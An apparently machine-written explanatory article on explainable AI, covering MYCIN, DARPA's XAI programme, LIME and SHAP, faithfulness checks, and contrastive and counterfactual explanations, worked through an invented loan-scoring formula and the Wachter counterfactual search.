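# Explainable AI: contrastive and counterfactual explanations and their uses in compliance, debugging and trust

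## What explainable AI is for

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on giving people understandable reasons for the outputs of AI systems. The people who want those reasons include an applicant whom a bank's software has turned down, an engineer looking for the fault in a program that reads X-rays, an official checking that a lender obeys the law, and a doctor deciding whether to act on a computer's suggestion. Most current work concerns machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to sort cases instead of following rules that people wrote.

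### Why a trained model is hard to read

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of two or more classes, such as flu or no flu. Each input is made up of features, such as a patient's temperature, the number of times a word occurs in an email, or the brightness of one pixel. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs match the known answers for a set of examples as closely as possible.

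A toy flu classifier with two features can be checked by hand. It gives 2 points for each degree of temperature above 37 °C and 1 point for each day of coughing, and it outputs "flu" when the score exceeds 5. A patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a three-day cough scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the output is "flu". On a chart of temperature against days of coughing, the patients who score exactly 5 lie on a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to the other.

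A neural network that classifies photographs does arithmetic with millions of learned numbers in many layers, and each layer's results feed the next. An engineer could print all of these numbers as a complete account of the calculation, but nobody could use it, because no single number stands for a concept such as "wolf", and each number's effect depends on many others and on the photograph. Such a model is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary ones, so even a short formula counts if its owner keeps it secret.

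### From printed rules to DARPA's programme

Early expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, hardly had this problem. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, contained rules such as this one: if the organism is Gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that with knowledge in this form, explaining an action can "simply entail printing each rule". When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing HOW showed the grounds for an earlier conclusion, which in one sample session was the physician's own reply to question 11.

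MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's retrospective chapter on the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and that the group then saw how an English version could be useful to physicians. The chapter gives five reasons for wanting explanations (understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion) and also describes where printed rules fell short. MYCIN did not store the reasons why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so its explanations were poorly suited to teaching anyone who did not already know the medicine. A simple typed question could also mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew.

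Interest in explainable AI slowed after the expert systems of the 1980s. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes its revival to evidence that ethical concerns or a lack of trust were keeping people from adopting AI applications. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats that programme as the start of XAI as a formal research enterprise. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a four-year effort in which eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme aimed for AI that users could understand, manage and "appropriately trust", so a good explanation of a bad recommendation should lower the user's trust.

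*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides looking back on DARPA's own programme, reports mixed results from user studies with 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. But explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The slides list these findings as takeaways, without the size of any effect.

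Researchers have been producing explanation methods much faster than they have been finding out whether the explanations help anyone. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, found more than 100 algorithms across 30 recent surveys, about 82% of them in fewer than five surveys each. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks. The analysis also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

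### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a study of European data protection law, distinguishes three purposes of an explanation for the person affected by a decision: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to alter it. One explanation may not serve all three. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know whether it rested on a mistaken or unlawful ground, while someone who wants a different answer next year needs to know what to change, and learning that their age counted against them doesn't help with that. European and American law both require reasons for some automated decisions, but on different terms.

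Developers want to find faults and can use technical detail that would overwhelm an applicant. A regulator cares less about any one case than about whether the overall pattern of decisions meets the rules. A user, such as a radiologist or an intelligence analyst, must decide whether to rely on a particular recommendation. Gunning and Aha list questions for such a user, including when the system succeeds and when it fails.

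Practitioners pursue some of these aims more often than others. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods about their goals in a recent project, allowing more than one answer. Understanding patterns in data and trust were each named by 20 respondents, debugging by 18 and compliance with regulations by only 3. The sample is small, and people who like such tools may have been more likely to respond, but the low figure for compliance seems at odds with the view of Sovrano and colleagues that new regulation increasingly drives efforts to open black boxes.

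### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The flu classifier above is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, usually because the model is too complicated to follow. Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well.

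DARPA's planners assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and drew a chart on which the most accurate kinds of model were the least explainable. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data, and Gunning and Aha do label it "notional". Rudin reports that on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of algorithms run on the same data varied by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results exposed errors in the data and led to much larger gains.

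Her case is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning brought major gains on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to build interpretable equivalents of large language models and many other modern systems, and that post hoc methods are often the only ones available.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, which is what a regulator looking for a pattern needs. A local explanation accounts for a single output and is generally what a refused applicant needs. The two can conflict without either being wrong, because a feature that matters a lot overall may have made no difference to a particular output.

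### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

Of the 34 people in the survey, 24 had used feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to an output. The two dominant methods can do this without access to the model's internals, by running it on new inputs.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain how a model classified an email, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, choosing weights that minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. f(z) is the model's output for a copy z, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is larger the closer the copy is to the original. LIME limits the number of words in the formula to keep it short. The weights on those words are the explanation, and they hold only for that email and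 close variants of it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's actual output and its average output among the features. For a linear model with independent features, each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the average patient of the flu classifier has a temperature of 37.5 °C and a two-day cough, which gives a score of 3. For the patient who scored 7, temperature contributes 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3 and coughing contributes 1 × (3 − 2) = 1, which add to the average score of 3 to make 7. In more complicated models the features interact, so a feature's contribution depends on which others are already known. SHAP averages that contribution over every order in which the features could become known. The exact calculation soon becomes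 impractical as the number of features grows, so software approximates it, often by assuming that the features are independent.

Attributions of this kind can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always in those about atheism. Such a word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many such words did worse on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore have favored the model that did worse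 on the web pages.

In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to account for such a large change.

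### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The students' new suspicion was correct because the model did depend on snow. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and a reader cannot judge this by how sensible the explanation looks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached them. Better decisions by users therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

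Real methods have failed in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for an image classifier's output. They replaced the classifier's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, still produced nearly the same pictures. These pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. They looked reasonable because people would expect the evidence for "bird" to be in the bird's outline. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM did change, so they passed the test, but passing is a minimum requirement and does not guarantee that they are right.

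An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin imagines a model that forecasts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the forecasts fairly accurately with a rule about race, and a judge who took that rule as the reason for a forecast would be badly misled. Rudin argues that some loss is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched a model completely would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. In one such test, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that mattered in models simple enough for the experimenters to know which features those were. In the survey by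 Moshkovitz and colleagues, 8 of the 34 practitioners had either skipped the question of faithfulness or assumed the answer without testing.

Even a faithful attribution gives its reader a list of numbers, which people seldom ask for. Miller drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people ask why one outcome occurred rather than another. An answer to that question is called a contrastive explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output.

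## A refused loan explained two ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this invented formula, in which income is in units of €10,000:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in the job

The bank approves applicants who score 8 or more, sends those who score from 6 to below 8 to a human reviewer, and refuses anyone below 6. Ana earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses her.

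When Ana asks why, she could have one of two alternatives in mind. If she expected to get the loan, she is asking why the bank refused her application rather than approving it, and the gap to explain is 3 points. If she only expected a person to look at it, she is asking why the bank refused it rather than reviewing it, and the gap is 1 point. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative someone contrasts it with the "foil". The fact in both of Ana's questions is the refusal, while the foil is approval in the first and review in the second.

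Her counterfactual explanations also depend on which other outcome she has in mind. These are the smallest changes to one feature that would be enough, with the other two left alone:

| Feature | Now | For review | For approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | €30,000 | €35,000 | €45,000 |
| Missed payments | 1 | not possible | 0 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 3 | 5 |

One cell has no number because payments are counted in whole units. Without the missed payment, Ana would score 8 and be approved without review.

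Like Ana, Ben earns €30,000 and has been in his job for two years, but he has never missed a payment. He scores 8 and gets the loan. If Ana asks why the bank approved Ben and not her, the only possible answer is her missed payment, because they differ in nothing else. That answer matches one of her three counterfactuals for approval but doesn't reveal the other two.

### What answers a contrastive question

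The same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant might explain by a drought and a World Health Organization official by the government's failure to store food. Both are causes, but the drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the lack of stores explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

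David Lewis had proposed that whatever explains why E happened rather than F must have helped cause E but would not have helped cause F if F had happened instead. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and the invitation from Monash explains this. His wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends at Oxford too, so the same wish would have helped cause a trip there. Lipton objects that this test accepts too many explanations. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have passed the test, since it could hardly have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer have explained why he chose Monash. By the same test, Ana's missed payment would explain why she did worse than any other applicant, even one who had also missed a payment.

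Lipton's Difference Condition requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact for which the foil has no corresponding cause. Ana missed a payment and Ben did not, so the missed payment explains the contrast with Ben. It does not explain the contrast with an applicant who earns €45,000, has been in her job for two years and has also missed a payment. This applicant scores 8 and differs from Ana only in income, although the missed payment lowered Ana's score by the same 3 points in both comparisons.

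The condition follows the logic of a controlled experiment, in which two cases share every possible cause except one. Lipton admits that it is too simple as it stands. He has no principled account of which causes "correspond", and he leaves open how to treat cases with several differences, some of which have opposite effects. Matching causes is easy in a table of loan applications, where every applicant has one entry for income. It is much harder with two photographs, because a pixel in one does not clearly correspond to any pixel in the other.

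### The unspoken foil

The psychologist Denis Hilton held that every why-question has a foil, and Miller lists this first among the four findings in his survey that he thinks AI researchers have missed. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That answer works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but it fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason to do that too.

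People usually leave the foil out and rely on the listener to guess it, which computers do badly. Lipton argued that a proper answer to "why refused rather than not refused?" would have to give all the causes, so that is a poor default reading of "why refused?". A system therefore has to ask for the foil or infer it, and Miller suggests that what would have been normal in the situation could be a clue. A person who names a foil shows which part of the model they have misunderstood, and the answer can be short. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" can mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes. Miller complains that most AI work on contrastive questions had not used this advantage, because it did not look for the difference between the two cases.

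The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also reports, think that some questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole causal chain. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute over whether all scientific explanations are contrastive or none are, but Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, regards it as merely linguistic. Refused loan applicants are an easier case because most of them had hoped for approval, which is the foil.

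### Comparing Ana with Ben, and with another Ana

When Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the foil is an outcome she never had. When she asks about Ben, the foil is his actual outcome. Borg and Bex, in *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation*, write these questions as "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P but Q?" respectively.

Miller later defined both for structural causal models, which are sets of equations, like the bank's very small formula, that say how each variable depends on others. In his account, an answer pairs what led to the fact with what leads to the foil. Comparing Ana's refusal with a hypothetical approval gives three pairs that each change one feature: one missed payment and none, €30,000 and €45,000, and two years and five. Comparing her with Ben gives only the first. Someone has to calculate the second half of a pair for the hypothetical approval,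 but can read it from Ben's application when comparing her with him.

Lipton thinks that when Ana asks about Ben, she usually wants to know what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Without Ben, that question is too vague, because a thing can fail to happen in many ways. Naming him makes it precise, because whatever he and Ana have in common stays fixed. They have equal incomes and equal years in the job, which rules out two of the three counterfactuals even if Ana doesn't know that these are equal.

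A comparison with a real person therefore explains something only if the matching counterfactual is true. The philosophical post *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* gives the example of a friend who bought a house when the writer did not. The friend wears black shoes and the writer wears red ones, but this explains nothing, because the friend would have bought the house even in red shoes. Such claims about people are hard to check, but the bank's formula can be checked with one line of arithmetic, by giving Ana Ben's value for the feature and seeing whether the outcome changes.

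The formula also scores each applicant separately, so Ben's approval played no part in Ana's refusal. Borg and Bex describe a case where John gets a loan and Harry does not, because John came first and there was only one loan to give. John's approval, the foil, is then part of the explanation, and a counterfactual about Harry's income could leave out the reason he was refused.

### The Contrastive Explanations Method

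In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method, an algorithm that applies the idea of contrast to neural networks. Its explanations have the form "this input is in class y because these features are present and those are absent". The present features, called the pertinent positive, are a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the class. The absent features, called the pertinent negative, are a minimal addition that would change the class. Both terms come from medicine, where the absence of sputum and chills in a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever points to flu rather than pneumonia.

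Ben's approval fits this form well. His income contributes 6 points and his years in the job contribute 2. He needs both to reach 8, so together they are the pertinent positive. The pertinent negative is a missed payment, which would have lowered his score to 5.

For an input x₀, the method finds a pertinent negative by searching for the addition δ that minimises

c × f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

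The function f is the model's score for the original class after the addition, minus its highest score for any other class. It falls as another class overtakes the original, but never below −κ, so a lead larger than κ brings no further benefit. The next two terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes and pushes most of them to exactly zero, while ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares and discourages any single large change. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds odd inputs badly, so the last term penalises additions that produce something unnatural. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. To find a pertinent positive, the method instead searches portions of the existing input and favours those that keep the original class when everything else is removed.

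On a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method on a company's invoices, which a neural network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. Experts reviewed 45 of them and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the features that LIME marked as favouring the class, which is less than two invoices below the result for pertinent positives. No rival method produced anything comparable to the pertinent negatives. The experts judged whether the reasons suited the classification, which does not test whether the reasons were faithful to the model. When the results were run back through the models in a separate check, every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. The method is built to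 select changes that do this, so the perfect score mainly shows that the search did not fail.

A pertinent negative is almost a counterfactual explanation, since it is a small change to the input that would have led to a different output, but it can only add things. Ana's most obvious counterfactual removes a missed payment, so the method could not produce it unless the bank recorded the same information in reverse, for example as a clean record that an applicant has or lacks. The method also selects the foil itself, by moving towards the nearest class. For one medium-risk invoice that could have become either low or high risk, it explained why the invoice was not high risk. For Ana the nearest outcome is review, so the explanation would not help her if she was asking about approval.

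### Definitions in logic

Researchers who want guarantees define explanations in logic. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) starts from two established definitions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation, in this sense, is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they were free to vary. Each of Ana's three features is by itself a contrastive explanation of her refusal. An abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive one, so hers must include all three. This is a formal example of Lipton's point that explaining a contrast takes much less than explaining a plain fact.

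These contrastive explanations name features without saying what values they should take. "Income" is a correct explanation for Ana, but earning €31,000 would not help her. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which gives the new values and lists what must stay the same to guarantee a different outcome. If Ana had no missed payment and still earned €30,000, she would score at least 6 however short her time in the job, so the bank could not refuse her outright. To be certain of approval, she would also have to keep her two years in the job. An ordinary counterfactual explanation describes a single alternative input without saying which features must stay the same.

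Comparisons between two real cases can also be expressed in logic. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions such as why two people with similar backgrounds received different credit ratings. The answer has a part for each case and a part that both share, and a computer looks for the shortest combination that accounts for both outcomes. For Ana and Ben, the separate parts are "one missed payment" and "no missed payment", and the shared part is an income of €30,000 and two years in the job. Without the shared part, the answer would be false, because someone with no income does not get a loan even with a clean record.

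### One word for several things

*A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* defines contrastive explanations as those that justify why the output is not different, and counterfactual explanations as those that show how it could be changed. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. Geibinger and colleagues found that "contrastive explanation", "counterfactual explanation" and "necessary reason" have all been used for the minimal part of an input whose change alters the classification.

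Some of the mixing of terms is deliberate. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *ReasonX*, use "contrastive" for what others call counterfactual, to avoid confusion with the counterfactuals of causal statistics. They therefore credit the 2017 study of European data protection law with introducing contrastive explanations, although its title uses the term "counterfactual explanations". The confusion they want to avoid is real, and *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) is devoted to it. The bank's formula would have approved Ana on €45,000, but it cannot settle whether she would then have repaid the loan, because that is a question about causes in the world rather than about the formula's predictions.

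Other papers use "counterfactual" differently. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses it for the foil. If someone asks why a vehicle took road A, the counterfactual is that it did not. Miller warns against this usage because it confuses a different outcome with a different cause. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation under the heading "Counterfactual explanations", then uses the most similar training example with a different label as its counterfactual. In that sense, Ben could be Ana's counterfactual if he were in the bank's training data.

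Borg and Bex accept that there can be more than one definition, which seems right. Readers can follow any of these usages as long as the writer makes clear whether the alternative is real or imagined, and whether the input or the outcome differs.

### When the two kinds coincide

For a given model and foil, a contrastive and a counterfactual explanation are equivalent when changing only the feature that the contrast cites would produce the foil. This is true when Ana is compared with Ben, because removing her missed payment would be enough to get her the loan. Comparisons where it isn't true are easy to find.

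A year ago Ana applied with the same income, no missed payments and one year in the job. She scored 7, and the bank sent her application to a reviewer. If she asks why it refused her this time, the right answer is again the missed payment, which lowered her score by 3 points while the extra year in the job raised it by 1. But without the missed payment she would score 8 and get the loan, rather than go back to the reviewer.

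The two explanations can also differ when there is no second case, because the shortest pair of reasons need not describe the smallest change. Geibinger and colleagues show this with a toy classifier of seabirds. It labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a gull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore a pelican. The smallest change that would make it a gull is to remove the pouch and make it small, since it already has the white body and webbed feet. But the shortest statement of why it is a pelican rather than a gull refers to a gull with a grey wing, because "grey wing" takes fewer words than "white body and webbed feet". An engineer who used that statement to decide what to change would alter three features when two are enough.

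Comparisons with real people most often go wrong because the people differ in several ways. Suppose Clara earns €50,000, has missed no payments and has been in her job for one year, which gives her a score of 11. Compared with Ana, she gets 4 more points for income, 3 more for her payment record and 1 fewer for time in the job. Clara got the loan because she earns more and has a clean record, but either would have been enough for Ana, who would score 9 with Clara's income or 8 with Clara's record. A letter that only compared Ana with Clara could leave Ana thinking she needed both.

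## Law school grades and diabetes risk: finding the smallest change

Ana's counterfactuals took one line of arithmetic each, because the bank's formula adds up only three features. With a neural network, a computer has to search for them. Many current search methods adapt the one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. An earlier method, by David Martens and Foster Provost, looked for words whose removal would stop a web page from being classified as "adult", but it could not add words or change a quantity such as income.

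Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values (v₁, v₂, …), and would have returned p′ if those variables had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …) and all others had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

The definition adapts an idea from the theory of knowledge, in which q explains someone's belief in p if they would stop believing p if q were false. If someone trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, even though it has no bearing on whether the colleague is trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes what a model's output depends on, and producing one doesn't require knowing how the world works.

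### The search, step by step

Training a neural network holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it learns. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Given an original input x and a target output y′, it looks for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

f(x′) is the model's output for the new input, so the first term is the squared gap between that output and the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the new input and the original. The number λ sets how much a missed target counts compared with a large change. The search goes as follows:

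1. Fill x′ with random values and choose a starting value for λ.
2. Adjust x′ in small steps, each of which lowers the total, until it stops falling. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard algorithm for training networks.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, raise λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat the whole process from other random values and keep the best result.

Ana's case shows why λ has to rise. Suppose that only her income may change, that the target is a score of 8, and that distance is the change in income in units of €10,000. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at an income of €32,500, which gives a score of only 5.5, because a further rise would add more to the distance than it took off the weighted gap. With λ = 1, the best income is €43,750 and the score is 7.75. With λ = 10, they are €44,875 and 7.975. As λ rises, the income approaches €45,000 but never reaches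 it, so someone has to decide when the gap is small enough.

With a neural network, the total can have many low points, and small downhill steps lead only to a nearby one, so the search restarts from different values. These runs can end in different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues suggest offering as a set.

### Measuring the size of a change

The formula works with any distance d, and the choice matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend this one as a starting point:

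d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The size of a change is the sum of the changes to all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD of income is the median of the differences between each person's income and the median income. For five people who earn €20,000, €30,000, €40,000, €50,000 and €500,000, the median is €40,000 and the MAD is €10,000. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would be about €186,000 because of the one very high earner. Dividing by the MAD puts euros and years on a common scale, where a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much.

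This distance also favours sparsity, meaning changes to only a few features, because it adds the sizes of the changes rather than their squares. Suppose Ana's missed payment can't be changed and the MADs of the other two features are €10,000 and one year. She could gain the 3 points she needs from €15,000 more income, or from €12,000 more income and another 0.6 years in her job. If we add the sizes, the first option has a distance of 1.5 and the second has 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, so changing income alone is closer. If we add the squares, the first has 2.25 and the second has 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8, so changing both features is closer and the explanation is longer.

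### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three features: grade average before law school, entrance exam score and race. Even this network has 941 weights. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and a predicted score of 0 is average. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change that would make the prediction average. After the predicted score, each cell below gives race, exam score and grade average, in that order.

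| Predicted score | Actual values | Squared distance | Squared distance, race held to 0 or 1 | MAD distance, race held to 0 or 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | 0, 39.0, 3.1 | 0.3, 39.0, 3.0 | 0, 38.4, 1.5 | 0, 34.0, 3.1 |
| 0.54 | 0, 48.0, 3.7 | 0.9, 47.9, 3.5 | 0, 45.9, −1.6 | 0, 32.4, 3.7 |
| −0.77 | 1, 28.0, 3.3 | −0.3, 28.1, 3.5 | 0, 28.9, 5.3 | 0, 33.5, 3.3 |
| −0.83 | 1, 28.5, 2.4 | −0.4, 28.6, 2.6 | 0, 29.4, 4.8 | 0, 35.8, 2.4 |
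| −0.57 | 0, 18.3, 2.7 | −1.0, 18.4, 2.9 | 0, 20.6, 8.4 | 0, 34.9, 2.7 |

With plain squared distance, the search treated race as a quantity and returned meaningless values such as −0.3. The fix was to run the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and keep the closer result. The grade averages then became absurd, with one student needing 8.4 and another −1.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, but this distance counts one point of either equally, so a huge change in grades added little to the distance.

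Dividing by each feature's standard deviation brought the grade averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5 but still changed all five. The MAD distance changed none of them. Its counterfactual for the last student was that, with an exam score of 34.9, the prediction would have been average.

The third and fourth students are black, and their counterfactuals change race as well as the exam score. Every change adds to the distance, so the search changes race only if that brings the output closer to the target. The predictions for these two students therefore depended on their race. Wachter and colleagues note that this does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since there may be a lawful justification for using race.

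The counterfactuals for the three white students don't change race, although they come from the same network. A counterfactual mentions only the features it changes, but the output may depend on many others. For example, the bank's decision to refuse Ana depended on her income, even if its letter mentions only the missed payment. A lender therefore cannot use an explanation that leaves race unchanged as evidence that race did not affect the decision. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

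### Diabetes risk

The second test used a similar network that estimates the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The search looked for changes that would give a woman a score of 0.5, keeping every feature within the range found in the training data. One woman would have needed a serum insulin level of 154.3 two hours into a test, and another would have needed 169.5. A third would have needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three changes led to a score of 0.51 instead of 0.5, and the formula makes small misses like this likely.

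From these short answers, each woman can see which entries in her medical record to check for mistakes. But the answers omit her present levels, so she cannot tell how large the change is. They also present insulin as if it could change on its own, but a doctor choosing a treatment would need to know what else would change with it. Wachter and colleagues gave three examples and did not test whether patients understood them.

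### The same calculation as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. DeepFool, an algorithm for producing such examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, as a counterfactual search does. However, the usual attacks measure distance in ways that favour tiny changes to many pixels. A person can hardly see the difference between the original and altered images, but the classifier gives them different labels.

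Such a picture is a correct counterfactual, because the model would have given a different output for it, but it is useless as an explanation. Roughly, it lies just outside the set of images that could be real. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is, and that the method was not yet reliable for images.

Definitions differ on when a counterfactual is an adversarial example. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben counts a counterfactual as adversarial if the model's new output is wrong. By his definition, approving Ana on €45,000 would be an ordinary counterfactual as long as she would repay the loan. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) instead call an altered input adversarial if no feature has changed by more than a small fixed amount.

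### Keeping counterfactuals plausible

Plausibility, meaning whether a counterfactual input could occur in reality, is also a problem with tabular data. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) describes a house that a model values at under £500,000. Adding bedrooms and changing nothing else might raise the valuation above that, but the house would still have the floor area of a cheaper one. The change is sparse, but the result does not resemble the houses that sell for more.

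Their method extends the Contrastive Explanations Method, whose autoencoder term penalises inputs that look unlike the training data as a whole. That term had let through a "3", made from a handwritten 5, that still looked like a 5. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore add a term that pulls the input towards typical members of the new class:

θ × ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − proto‖₂²

ENC is the half of the autoencoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The prototype, proto, is the average of those lists for the few members of the new class most similar to the original image. The constant θ sets the strength of the pull.

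One measure of plausibility uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the old class and the other only on the new class. It divides the new-class autoencoder's error in rebuilding the counterfactual by the old-class autoencoder's error, so a ratio below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like its new class. Over 1,500 handwritten digits, the ratio averaged 1.56 for the basic search, 1.36 with the autoencoder term and 1.16 with the prototype term, so even with the prototype term the digits still looked slightly more like their old class. The prototype term also cut the average search time from 13 seconds to 3. On measurements of cell nuclei from breast tissue, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94.

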